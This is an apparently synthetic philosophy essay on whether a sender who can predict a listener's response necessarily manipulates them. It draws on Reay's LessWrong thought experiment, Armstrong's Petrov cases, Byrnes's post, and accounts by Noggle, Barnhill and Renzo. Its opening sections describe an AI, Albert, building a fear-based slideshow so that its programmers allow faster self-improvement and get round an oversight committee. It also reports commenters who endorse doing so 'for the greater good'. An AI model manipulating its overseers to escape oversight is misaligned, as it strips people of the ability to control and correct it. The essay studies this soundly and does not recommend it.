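# Is it manipulation to inform someone whose response you can predict?

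## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In ethics, manipulation means influencing people without force or threats, but not simply by giving them good reasons. Guilt trips and nagging are everyday examples. Saying that one person manipulated another is usually a criticism, and philosophers disagree about what makes it fair. Most people would not expect the criticism to apply to someone who states only truths and applies no pressure. On one view, however, it always applies if the speaker can reliably predict how the listener will respond. According to this view, the speaker knows what each fact, wording or format would lead the listener to do, so choosing among them means choosing the response. Doctors, teachers and salespeople are often in roughly that position. The view was stated bluntly in an online discussion about AI.

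### Albert's two slideshows

Douglas Reay's *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* (2014) is a thought experiment published on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. It describes Albert, a young AI whose programmers let it improve itself slowly so that they can check each change. Albert's goal is to be "friendly", which on the forum meant roughly acting in people's real interests. It also wants to be transparent, so that the programmers can catch any mistakes it makes. While they are out getting coffee, Albert discovers Bertram, an AI that a financial company has built to guide its investments. The company is letting Bertram improve itself as fast as it can. Albert concludes that Bertram will soon overtake it, that this would be dangerous, and that the programmers ought to let Albert improve faster.

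Albert prepares a slideshow that presents the facts as accurately and neutrally as possible. It then models the programmers' reactions and predicts that the slideshow will fail. The programmers have signed a contract that forbids faster self-improvement without an oversight committee's approval, and after seeing the neutral slides they will follow that procedure and hope for the best. So Albert builds a second version, with phrases that recall horror films the programmers have seen and arguments that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth. It predicts that this version will work. Reay asks whether a truly friendly AI would show "the transparent one, or the manipulative one."

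That question presupposes that only one of the slideshows is manipulative. Most people who replied accepted this and argued about whether the emergency justified manipulation. One participant did not accept it, almost certainly the user VAuroch, to whom a later contributor attributes the point. VAuroch first argued that manipulation would serve our interests if we were certain to regret the choice we would otherwise make. Someone objected that an AI able to foresee this regret with certainty should also be able to explain the reasons for it. VAuroch answered that people can take in evidence with perfect clarity and still not be moved enough to act, in which case the AI must bring their emotions into line with the logic.

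VAuroch argued that manipulation can be as ordinary as changing the format of data "while remaining perfectly truthful", or presenting conclusions as slides instead of plain text, if the AI has determined that the response will differ. More generally, VAuroch claimed that someone who can reliably predict your actions "cannot help but manipulate you", since "the mere fact of providing you with information" will influence what you do in a known way.

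In a comment from another discussion, which LessWrong reproduces in *All of VAuroch's Comments + Replies*, the same user argued that if an AI's model of people is good enough to predict what they will do with the data they receive, the AI already has a weak form of the power to control them by talking. VAuroch also argued that a friendly AI requires such a model, or at least the ability to build one, because designing a friendly AI means understanding people well enough to predict whether an outcome would satisfy them. If both points are right, a well-meaning AI cannot avoid the problem by knowing less. Another user replied that an accurate model gives no such power, since a person who knew everything about physics still could not walk through walls. This is a fair objection to any claim of unlimited control. It has less force against the weak form, which only lets the speaker choose among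 responses that some available message would produce.

### Three readings of the claim

It helps to have neutral names for the two parties. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver is the one whose beliefs or actions it may change. "Format" here covers wording, order and medium, and also the choice of which true facts to include. VAuroch's remarks then support three different claims:

- The broad reading: a sender who informs a receiver manipulates that receiver whenever the sender can reliably predict the response.
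- The knowledge reading: a sender manipulates by choosing a format while knowing what difference it will make to the response.
- The purpose reading: a sender manipulates by choosing a format in order to get that response.

The remark about emotions and logic fits the purpose reading, because the AI adjusts its message to produce a particular decision. The remark about slides and plain text is the knowledge reading, because it leaves out the purpose and its only test is whether the AI has determined that the response will differ. The closing generalisation, which leaves out even the comparison between formats, is the broad reading, or "the prediction claim" for short.

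The broad reading entails the knowledge reading, and for senders who can predict reliably the knowledge reading entails the purpose reading. A sender who knows what difference a format will make can predict the response to it, and so already manipulates if the broad reading is true. A reliable predictor who picks a format to get a response also knows that the format will get it, and so manipulates if the knowledge reading is true. (A sender who merely hopes that a format will work has the purpose without the knowledge, but the prediction claim does not concern such senders.)

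The converse entailments do not hold. A passer-by who tells a tourist that the museum is closed may know that the tourist will turn back, without having considered how the tourist would respond to any other wording. This is manipulation on the broad reading but not on the knowledge reading. A clerk might read out the standard version of a notice because the rules favour it, while knowing that a different version would produce a different reaction. That is manipulation on the knowledge reading but not on the purpose reading.

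Because of this order, an objection to the broad reading may not affect the purpose reading, but a convincing counterexample to the purpose reading would refute all three. Such a counterexample would be a case in which a sender picks a format for its predicted effect and yet does not manipulate.

The readings also differ on Albert's neutral slideshow. Before Albert ran its model, that slideshow was simply an honest report. Afterwards, Albert knows that it will send the programmers to the oversight committee and that the other version would not. On the broad and knowledge readings, showing the neutral slides now manipulates the programmers into consulting the committee, even though the slides are the same. On the purpose reading, Albert can still show them innocently, provided it chooses them for their accuracy and not for the reaction they will bring. Only the purpose reading therefore leaves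 room for Reay's contrast between a transparent version and a manipulative one. It is also close to the view of another commenter, who thought Albert's fault was optimising over the programmers' predicted reactions.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

The word "manipulation" has two senses. In the neutral sense, it means any deliberate steering of another's behaviour and implies no moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) cites papers by the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and colleagues that use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". In the critical sense, manipulation is influence that is open to moral objection although it is neither force nor threat, and the dispute is about what makes it objectionable.

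In the neutral sense, the prediction claim is mild, close to the observation that informed people act on their information and that some speakers can predict how. In the critical sense, it is an accusation against every parent and adviser who knows an audience well. An argument that establishes the claim in the neutral sense does not justify the critical conclusion. VAuroch did not specify a sense, and the suggestion that manipulation can be in our best interest fits both the neutral sense and a critical sense in which good results can outweigh the objection.

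Several other kinds of influence border on manipulation or overlap with it. Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving reasons they can assess. Albert's first slideshow is an attempt at it.

Coercion lies at the other extreme. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply. Albert's second slideshow plays on fear, but he makes no threat in this sense, because he does not propose to cause the harm it warns of.

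Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, and true statements can do this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives an example in which the deceiver relies on predicting the listener's response. Pavel is going to Pinsk and knows that Trofim distrusts him. He truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim concludes, as Pavel intended, that he is going to Minsk. So whether or not the prediction claim is right, a sender can deceive while saying only true things, or by silence or omission. But the prediction claim also covers senders who, unlike Pavel, don't intend to cause a false belief.

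Framing is choosing one way of presenting a fact over another, such as "90% survive" over "10% die". A framing effect occurs when people choose differently in response to two logically equivalent statements. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives that definition but denies that treating such statements alike is a general requirement of rationality. If he is right, choosing differently because of a frame does not by itself show that someone reasoned badly.

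Selective disclosure is stating only truths while choosing which truths to state. It can steer people even when each truth is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste simply because the labels include information about health but not taste.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions about manipulation that are easy to confuse. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulation. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is.

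A person can be confident that an influence is manipulation and still be unsure whether it is wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. This is plainly manipulation, and many people would think it justified. Some would add that it remains wrong "pro tanto", meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, but the lives at stake outweigh that reason. Others would say that in such a case there is no moral reason against it.

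Most of the LessWrong discussion was about evaluation. One commenter retold Reay's story with a gifted school-leaver in place of Albert. The school-leaver wants to skip college for an excellent job, and he can win over his old-fashioned father only by pretending that the job will leave him time for lectures. The commenter concluded that both he and Albert should go ahead "for the greater good". Others wanted the AI to commit in advance never to manipulate its programmers, since an AI willing to do so is less trustworthy in most circumstances. Both sides assumed that they could recognise manipulation. The prediction claim is an answer to the identification question. If it is true, that assumption fails, and a commitment never to manipulate would forbid Albert to show either slideshow.

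Answers to the two questions also limit each other. The encyclopedia notes that if manipulation is every form of influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and if manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few would accept. Combining the prediction claim with the strict view that manipulation is always wrong leads to a more extreme conclusion, that a sender who knew the receiver well enough could not permissibly tell them anything, even good reasons. Anyone who finds this absurd has to give up the claim, the strict view, or the critical sense of "manipulation".

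*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later post from the same community, argues that the line people ordinarily draw between guidance and manipulation is deeply incoherent and tied to mistaken intuitions about free will. Whether that is right depends partly on how well the more careful accounts of the line handle particular cases.

### Three test cases

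Three such cases make the accounts easier to compare. In each, the sender says nothing false and knows how the receiver will respond.

In the first, a surgeon must tell a patient about the risk of an operation. The surgeon knows that patients consent more often when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die, and gives the survival figure. The contrast comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, as *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) notes. Similarly, some clinicians in *Ethical Management of Elective Surgery Waiting Lists* (2025) describe a 10% risk of morbidity as less palatable to patients than a 90% chance of uncomplicated surgery. The case does not specify why the surgeon picks the survival figure. It may be habit, kindness to a frightened patient, or a wish to secure consent to an operation that the surgeon thinks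 best.

The second case is a teacher whose pupil believes that heavy stones fall faster than light ones. The teacher knows that algebra won't convince the pupil but that a different explanation will. If the pupil were right, a heavy stone tied to a light one should fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because the pair is heavier, but also more slowly, because the light stone would hold the heavy one back. The teacher gives that explanation, and the pupil comes to believe something true for a reason that the pupil can assess. Since the teacher chose the explanation because it would convince, this is manipulation even on the purpose reading, the narrowest of the three. A defender of that reading must either accept that the teacher manipulated the pupil or say which purposes matter.

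In the third case, a used-car seller mentions the low mileage, new tyres and recent service, but leaves out everything that might put a buyer off. Every statement is true and relevant. The seller knows that this list will produce a sale and that a fuller one would not. Whether this is manipulation may depend largely on how the buyer interprets the omissions. One buyer expects sellers to keep quiet about faults and allows for that, while another takes the list for a fair summary and buys the car believing it has no serious defects.

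## The argument that a sender who can predict cannot avoid manipulating

VAuroch stated the prediction claim in a few sentences, without a worked-out argument. The best case for it starts from the fact that a sender who understands the receiver well has no neutral option to retreat to, since silence has predictable effects too. In steps:

1. The sender knows how the receiver would respond to each message the sender could send, and to silence.
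2. The sender has to send one of those messages or stay silent.
3. Anyone who picks an option while knowing what it will lead to chooses what it leads to. So the sender chooses the receiver's response.
4. Choosing another person's response for them is manipulation.

The sender therefore manipulates the receiver, whatever the sender says or leaves unsaid. Albert is in this position because even if he showed no slides, the programmers would carry on as before.

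The first two premises only describe the sender's situation. Few real senders fit the first premise exactly, but a defender can limit the argument to those who come close. Even then, the premise requires more than the prediction claim does, because the sender must know what every alternative would have led to. The passer-by outside the closed museum does not know this, so the argument, if it works, supports the knowledge reading and not the broad one.

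The argument does not cover every knowledgeable sender either. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient will go on smoking whatever anyone says. The doctor predicts the response perfectly but cannot change it by choosing a different message. How much a sender can steer someone depends on how many different responses the available messages would produce, and predicting those responses accurately does not increase their number.

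The argument depends mainly on its last two premises, which use "choosing a response" in different senses. In a weak sense, people choose every consequence they know their actions will have, so someone who takes the last seat on a bus chooses that the next passenger will stand. In a strong sense, people choose a result only if they settle on it and act to bring it about. The third premise is true in the weak sense, but the fourth is plausible only in the strong sense. The words "for them" make the fourth seem more plausible by suggesting that the sender decides and the receiver merely carries out the decision. The argument is valid only if "choosing a response" keeps one meaning throughout. If that is the weak meaning, the fourth premise more or less restates the prediction claim and needs its own argument.

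### Petrov's breakfast

Stuart Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* (2020) offers the most useful test of that premise, by telling the story of a real decision in six versions. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw early warning satellites report the launch of five nuclear missiles towards the Soviet Union. His orders were to pass the report on, which could easily have led to nuclear war, but he disobeyed them. Armstrong uses the versions to ask whether Petrov decided freely.

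The first three cases differ only in timing and in what other people know. In one, the incident is over and everyone knows how it ended; in another, Petrov is still deciding; in the third, he has decided but nobody else knows what he chose. Armstrong argues that if Petrov is free while he is deciding, then it remains true afterwards that he was free, and learning the outcome cannot change this. It does not seem that Petrov's freedom could depend on how much someone else knows.

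In the fourth version, we know that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. This is more disturbing than knowing only that his decision had causes, because now we know what one of them was. In the fifth, someone gave him the porridge to determine his decision, and Armstrong calls this manipulation. In the sixth, a man with a gun forces Petrov to keep the report to himself. Armstrong calls this coercion, although Petrov still has a kind of choice, since he could refuse and die. Armstrong takes the sixth version to suggest that the freedom people care about depends partly on circumstances outside the person.

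The puzzling fifth version adds two things to the fourth, knowledge and the purpose of the person serving breakfast. Armstrong says it adds only knowledge, and asks why the purpose matters when somebody had to decide what Petrov ate. A version between the two would test the prediction claim. In it, a cook knows exactly what the porridge will do, but serves it because the eggs have run out.

Armstrong discusses something similar later in the post. An AI butler must either give Petrov breakfast or let him go hungry, and both have consequences. Armstrong holds that serving eggs is not manipulation if the butler doesn't know their effect, and that finding out doesn't make it manipulation. He proposes a butler that knows how it influences Petrov's decisions but gives that influence no weight. If he is right, the fourth premise is false in the weak sense, because the butler picks a breakfast knowing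 what Petrov will decide and still does not manipulate him.

One reader of Armstrong's post disagreed, arguing that if an adult gives a child what looks like a water gun but fires a chemical round, the adult is responsible for any deaths, even though the child freely pulls the trigger. The better the adult can predict what will happen, the closer the offence moves from negligence towards murder. On this view, Armstrong is wrong to treat such knowledge as innocent.

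The reader is right that foresight makes people responsible for more of what follows from their actions, but foresight alone does not make an influence manipulative. A butler who knew that porridge would start a war, and served it because the eggs had run out, would bear much of the responsibility. But he would be at fault for letting a war start, not for manipulating Petrov. In the water gun example, the adult also deceives the child about the gun, and someone dies, but the prediction claim requires neither. If the adult instead hands over a real water gun, knowing that the child will immediately soak his sister, the adult is partly responsible for the wet sister but has not manipulated the child.

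### Byrnes on the uncaused will

Armstrong assumes there is a real difference between the innocent breakfast and the manipulative one. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI with brain-like motivations, doubts this. In his May 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a false picture of the will.

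The picture comes from a habit of treating our own reactions as properties of things, as when we call a birthday exciting. Byrnes suggests that we likewise treat our surprise at what people do as a sign that they are unpredictable by nature. Sometimes only the details surprise us. We can't foresee exactly how someone will reach for a mug, but we expect them to drink the coffee. We then say that they wanted the coffee, and we imagine that nothing caused the want. Any explanation of the want therefore feels like a threat to the person's freedom, and a more confident explanation feels like a greater threat. Byrnes says he might see himself as somewhat "puppeteered" by the hormone that an empty stomach releases.

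On this view, a person is manipulated when the causes of their action lead back to someone else's will. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and they press it, we treat Bob as the real origin of the press. But every will has earlier causes. Even a person's deepest desires come from their biology, history and surroundings, which include other people. Someone who understood all these causes would never find an uncaused will, and so could not sort actions by whose will started them. Byrnes concludes that the better you can model someone, the less coherent it is to say that you are, or are not, manipulating them. He compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where there is no such thing as letting the rocks express themselves.

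Byrnes thinks that people also tend to call an influence "counsel" if it seems good and "manipulation" if it seems bad. People who become skilled at changing what others want usually see their own influence as the good kind, which is why books on the subject have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* that avoid the word "manipulation".

The prediction claim looks right only while we think of the sender as a first cause and the receiver as a mechanism. When a response follows predictably from a message, the sender's will intuitively seems to be the only one at work. But the sender's will has causes too. Suppose a school inspector could predict that the teacher would use the example of the tied stones. By the same reasoning, the teacher would be the inspector's instrument, and the pupil's new belief would be the inspector's doing. Byrnes's argument removes this contrast between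 sender and receiver. If it succeeds, "predictors always manipulate" is no better than "predictors never manipulate", since both use an idea that does not apply to people one understands well enough to predict.

There is some evidence against Byrnes's account of the ordinary idea. In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) asked people about scenarios in which neuroscientists could predict decisions from brain activity. Their results suggest that most people do not see even perfect prediction as a threat to free will unless it also raises concerns about manipulation. If so, people already distinguish between predicting someone and manipulating them, even when the prediction is perfect. This does not refute Byrnes, because people's verdicts on a scenario may not reveal the picture behind them, but it makes it harder to present the prediction claim as implied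 by ordinary usage.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers of Byrnes's post argued that the ordinary concept can survive without the mistaken picture. One pointed out that "wanting" need not involve anything uncaused. Engineers say a system controls for something if it works to reduce the gap between a target and the actual state, as a thermostat does, and they can also ask what caused the system to work that way. This reader thought much of the ordinary way of thinking needed only a little repair.

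Another offered a description of deception that does not mention free will. One party says something false or partly true, which predictably gives the other party incorrect beliefs, and the second party then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This description could fit two fully predictable people. Byrnes replied that particular examples may not refer to free will, but the background ideas people learn to think about them with do. That may explain how people acquired the concept, but it does not show that nothing real fits the description.

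Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher whose work the post had criticised, objected to Byrnes's statement that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms distinguished plans from values. When he learned on his way home that an accident had closed the road, he took a detour. The news changed his plan but not his values. He did worry about an AI that warps someone's values with a series of facts, such as intense stories about the suffering of pigs. Byrnes then added a note saying that his statement might have been too strong. The distinction is useful for the tourist outside the closed museum, who still likes museums. It is less useful for the used-car buyer, who may have good reason to complain even though the seller changes only the buyer's plan.

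Another suggested test is whether the outcome depends on who the receiver is. Suppose an AI wants everyone to choose a future full of pink ponies. If it is manipulating people, it will adapt its arguments until even someone who hates horses agrees, so we can predict how each conversation will end without knowing anything about the other person. To predict the result of honest advice, we would need to know the person. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a similar test: if you ask an AI for help with buying shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever your tastes were, it has probably manipulated you. Someone replied that a shop might truthfully tell you it has only blue shoes in stock.

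That answer shows that the test is not a satisfactory definition, but a sender can still predict perfectly and pass it. A good bookseller may know exactly which novel each regular customer will choose after hearing an honest description of three. The bookseller bases these predictions on the customers' tastes, and would predict different choices if their tastes were different.

Byrnes accepts that some rigorous notions, such as a system optimising for a result, overlap with much of what people mean by these words. He still doubts whether any of them is exact enough to build into a very capable AI, where a small error might matter enormously. A moral criticism doesn't need to be that precise, and few useful ones are, since even words like "cruel" have borderline cases.

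### What the argument would condemn

Even if the concept is sound, the prediction claim has consequences that are hard to accept. It implies that whatever the teacher does wrongs the pupil, or is at least open to objection. This includes telling the story of the tied stones, giving the algebra (which will predictably leave the mistake in place) and saying nothing.

The problem gets worse with better reasoners. A mathematician can be nearly certain that a competent colleague will accept a short valid proof, because the colleague is competent. A careless colleague is harder to predict, since they might miss a step or stubbornly reject the result. The prediction claim implies that showing the proof to the competent colleague is manipulation, while showing it to the careless one may not be. It would be odd if people became easier to manipulate as they got better at recognising good reasons.

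A defender could accept all this without contradiction and say that manipulation is everywhere, but that some of it is much worse than the rest. Armstrong's paper drew a similar response from one reader, who remarked that an AI entangled with human life will influence people whatever it does, and that we have to decide which changes in their behaviour matter. But that decision would then separate objectionable influence from the rest, which the accusation of manipulation was supposed to do. The defender is using "manipulation" in its neutral sense, so we still need to know what is wrong with the influences that deserve criticism.

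### What a predictor owes the receiver

A sender could try to avoid manipulating people by not learning how they will respond, but this is not an attractive option. A doctor who refused to learn how patients understand percentages would explain things worse without respecting patients any more. Armstrong thinks restricting what an AI knows would be equally foolish.

The opposite approach is to share the knowledge. A comment on Armstrong's post suggests that the butler tell Petrov what it knows about how breakfast will affect his later choices, so that Petrov can resist the porridge's influence if he does not endorse it. The commenter admits that explanation has limits when the gap in intelligence is large. It also has limits between equals, because nobody can pass on everything they know, and even someone who listed every fact would have to choose which to put first.

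Sharing knowledge is also a demanding standard, because it rules out some well-meant omissions. Breakey (2023) describes a discussion in which Anna gives Bob only accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true. She deliberately leaves out other facts because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey argues that Anna has still manipulated Bob, though by rational means. Anyone who agrees will probably also object to the used-car seller, who omits facts for a worse reason. The teacher can meet the standard, because saying "I'm telling you about the tied stones because I think it will convince you" would not weaken the argument about the stones.

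If the prediction claim is right, however, sharing the knowledge would not help. The butler can predict how Petrov will respond to the explanation, so choosing to give it again means choosing Petrov's response. A butler who explains everything and one who explains nothing would both be manipulating him. Most people would think the first treats Petrov much better, and an account of manipulation should be able to explain why.

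### Crowded trains and unavoidable frames

Some defenders of nudging start from the same fact as the prediction claim and reach the opposite conclusion. A nudge subtly steers people's choices without force or significant financial incentives. The standard definition by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, quoted in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025), describes a nudge as a feature of how options are presented that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way". A common example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level because customers will then choose it more often.

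The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the defence that some framing is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate, or give both and put one first. Since every option pushes people in some direction, the argument goes, choosing the direction deliberately can't be manipulative.

The encyclopedia's reply is an analogy. Jones is going to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he will inevitably bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. Similarly, the fact that people are always subject to some accidental influences does not by itself justify deliberately using such influences on them.

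Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, replies in more detail to a closely related defence, which holds that a nudge does not wrong anyone if it only replaces existing influences with others of the same kind. Douglas imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air, giving customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Many people would find this wrong. Yet brain chemistry already influences everyone's appetite, so the spray also replaces one set of influences with another of the same kind. The new influence is deliberate rather than accidental, and it probably pushes people towards different food, but the same is true of placing food at eye level.

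One could answer that the spray interferes with people's bodies and the shelf does not. Douglas doubts that this difference is enough, because the right to control one's body may rest on a deeper right to govern oneself, which critics think nudges violate too. He leaves defenders of nudging with four options, all with drawbacks: accepting the spray, admitting that some ordinary nudges wrong people, finding a difference that matters, or insisting without argument that there is one.

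Neither reply shows that deliberate framing is always wrong. Jones uses physical force to damage someone's prospects, while a surgeon who gives the survival rate may only want to calm a frightened patient. But the subway story does show that two bumps in the same crowded car can differ morally, even though some bumping was inevitable. It is therefore a mistake to treat every frame as acceptable because some frame is unavoidable, as the defence of nudging does, or to treat every frame as wrong, as the prediction claim does. If Jones was wrong because of what he used the bump for, or what it did to his rival, the other passengers don't share his fault.

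A defender of the prediction claim might object that the other passengers are innocent because they don't know whom they will bump. But a passenger could know this and still not shove anyone. Just before the train brakes, she might see that she will fall against a student if she leans left and against a man with a suitcase if she leans right. She can still choose badly, for instance by leaning left because she dislikes students, or by not caring that the student is holding hot coffee. Similarly, the surgeon has to put one figure first and knows what difference the order will make. That alone gives the patient no reason to complain, but the surgeon's motive might, and so might the order's effect on the patient's ability to weigh the risk.

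## The view that manipulation depends on what the message does to the receiver's reasoning

The mathematician who expects a competent colleague to accept a valid proof would expect the colleague to object if one step were wrong. Suppose someone instead waits until the colleague is exhausted and then presents a proof with a gap, knowing that tired people skip steps. The prediction that the colleague will accept this proof may be just as reliable, but it would come true whether or not the proof was valid.

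Many philosophers distinguish manipulation from persuasion roughly by what the message does to the receiver's reasoning, or by what the sender intends it to do, and not by how well the sender can foresee the response. If they are right, choosing another person's response for them is not always manipulation, even in the strong sense of "choosing", and the last premise of the argument for the prediction claim is false. The teacher with the tied stones settles on a response and acts to bring it about, but the response is the pupil's own recognition that a belief contradicts itself. If the teacher does not manipulate the pupil, the case refutes the purpose reading and the two broader readings.

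This reply depends on what counts as interfering with someone's reasoning. Philosophers have offered several accounts, which differ on whether some senders who tell only the truth are manipulating the receiver.

### Bypassing and perverting deliberation

The simplest suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal advertisement that makes people drink Coke without thinking about it. Such advertisements probably don't work, but if they did, they would clearly be manipulative. However, ordinary manipulators can rarely do this. People who give in to a guilt trip have usually thought about it, sometimes for days. Information, too, almost always affects people through their thinking, so by this definition hardly anyone could manipulate by informing.

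Joseph Raz's version is less demanding. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, Raz says manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The last two versions of Petrov's story illustrate the contrast. The man with the gun makes it deadly for Petrov to report the missiles, while whoever serves the porridge leaves his options as they were and changes how he chooses among them.

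The view then depends on what counts as perverting a decision. Counting every influence other than a reason seems to condemn too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs are not obviously manipulative, even though they may give smokers no new information. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct, and the appeal often works through feeling more than through facts. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, adds the case of someone who asks for a date flirtatiously. Flirting changes minds by means other than understanding, but it need not be manipulation.

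Raz's defenders could widen the idea of a reason so that some emotional appeals count as rational persuasion, since fear is a sensible response to lung cancer. But as the encyclopedia points out, we would then have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is nearly the question we started with.

### Bad reasons and misplaced feelings

Claudia Mills proposed in 1995 that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Iago does this in Shakespeare's *Othello* when he encourages Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of Desdemona's infidelity, knowing that it proves nothing. The handkerchief really has turned up in another man's possession. Iago also hasn't bypassed Othello's reasoning, because Othello does reason about the handkerchief.

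Some manipulators, however, offer no reasons. Barnhill describes a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers, because the smell will make them more inclined to make an offer. The homeowner never suggests that the smell is a reason to buy the house. If this is manipulation, as Barnhill thinks, Mills's definition is too narrow.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulative action in a way that covers both Iago and the homeowner. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, which Noggle calls ideals, and someone acts manipulatively by trying to make another person fall further short of them. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

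On this view, someone can manipulate by telling the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays. Jill's employer may be about to lay people off, and Jack reminds her of this because he expects anxiety to make her easier to bully into visiting his family. What he says is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. If Jill were about to take out a large mortgage, the same reminder could be good advice.

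Noggle's account also explains why graphic warnings and moral appeals can be acceptable, because it depends on the direction in which the sender means to move the receiver, not on whether the method is rational. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener feels sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling", as he does a psychologist's use of conditioning to give patients desires that match their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. The philosopher Jason Hanna, whom the encyclopedia quotes, similarly limits manipulation to non-rational means that affect someone's deliberation "for the worse".

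On this account, if a smoker knows the risks but hardly feels them, a picture of diseased lungs may bring their fear closer to a reasonable level. The same picture could push a smoker who already overestimates the danger further from that level. A health ministry that prints one picture for everybody will probably have both effects. It acts manipulatively, in Noggle's sense, only if it is trying to frighten people more than it thinks the danger warrants.

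VAuroch offered the example of an AI that brings people's emotions into line with the logic as a case of manipulation. On Noggle's view it is counselling, provided that the AI really believes the emotions fall short of what the facts call for. Albert thinks the programmers are too calm, so he could perhaps defend the phrases from horror films as a way of making them suitably alarmed. But he also uses arguments that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth. If those arguments persuade only people who misunderstand the mathematics, Albert must know that they are faulty, and he manipulates the programmers on both Mills's definition and Noggle's.

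Barnhill thinks Noggle is almost right but his definition covers too much. She compares two fictional stories in which an adviser gets George W. Bush to approve torture and the invasion of Iraq. In one, Dick Cheney plays on Bush's insecurity and wish to be a tough guy by telling him that he makes decisions others lack the courage to make. Barnhill counts this as manipulation. In the other, Karl Rove tells him that decisions that look tough will help him win re-election. Rove believes this, and Bush goes ahead because he wants to be re-elected. Bush may be falling short of an ideal by giving far too much weight to his career. But Barnhill does not think Rove has manipulated him, because appealing to people's self-interest is not necessarily manipulative, even if it makes them more selfish than they should be.

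Barnhill therefore adds the condition that the manipulator makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in that person's self-interest, or are likely not in their self-interest in the circumstances. "Typically" covers cases such as a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. The medicine is good for him, but giving in to flirtation is not usually a good way to make medical decisions.

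The added condition about self-interest seems to exclude some cases that many would call manipulation. Suppose a man is about to visit his sick mother, and a friend who wants company dwells on how tiring the journey will be until the man decides to stay at home. Many would call the friend manipulative, even though staying at home is easier for the man and people who avoid tiring journeys often benefit. Barnhill could answer that neglecting one's mother is not really in one's interest. But if self-interest includes being a good son, it is no longer clear that Rove appealed to Bush's self-interest.

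### Mistakes and shortfalls

Faulty beliefs and feelings do not explain every familiar kind of manipulation. A teenager who nags for a new phone may not mislead anyone. The parent knows what the teenager wants and may still believe, correctly, that the old phone is good enough.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to cover such cases too by defining manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, as in the earlier account, or an "akratic" choice, meaning one that goes against the chooser's better judgement. On this account, the nagging works by getting the parent to give in while still thinking it would be better to refuse.

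Pressure may not always work like this. After a month of nagging, a parent might decide to buy a teenager a phone for the sake of peace and quiet. That could be a sensible decision, since the teenager has made refusing more unpleasant. If the teenager still manipulated the parent, the manipulation did not depend on the parent making a mistake. This difficulty matters less for the prediction claim than for the theory of manipulation in general, because someone who only provides information is not usually wearing anyone down.

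According to Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, manipulators intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, "in order to induce them to fall short" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit the victim's ability to reason, and so need it to be working, rather than bypassing it.

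Renzo gives a good example in an earlier paper. Governments sometimes hide the real aims of a war, such as financial or strategic advantage, because people would not support the war if they knew. Citizens who carefully consider the official justification and conclude that they ought to fight may have made no error in their reasoning. The government relies on their willingness to do what they think is right.

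Renzo can condemn manipulation even when it turns out well, because of the phrase about the wrong reason. If Albert is right about Bertram, the programmers ought to let Albert improve faster. But if they agree because the slides reminded them of a frightening film, they do the right thing for a bad reason, and Albert has deliberately caused this. The teacher could have done something similar by telling the pupil that clever children believe all stones fall equally fast. The pupil would have ended up with much the same belief, but out of vanity.

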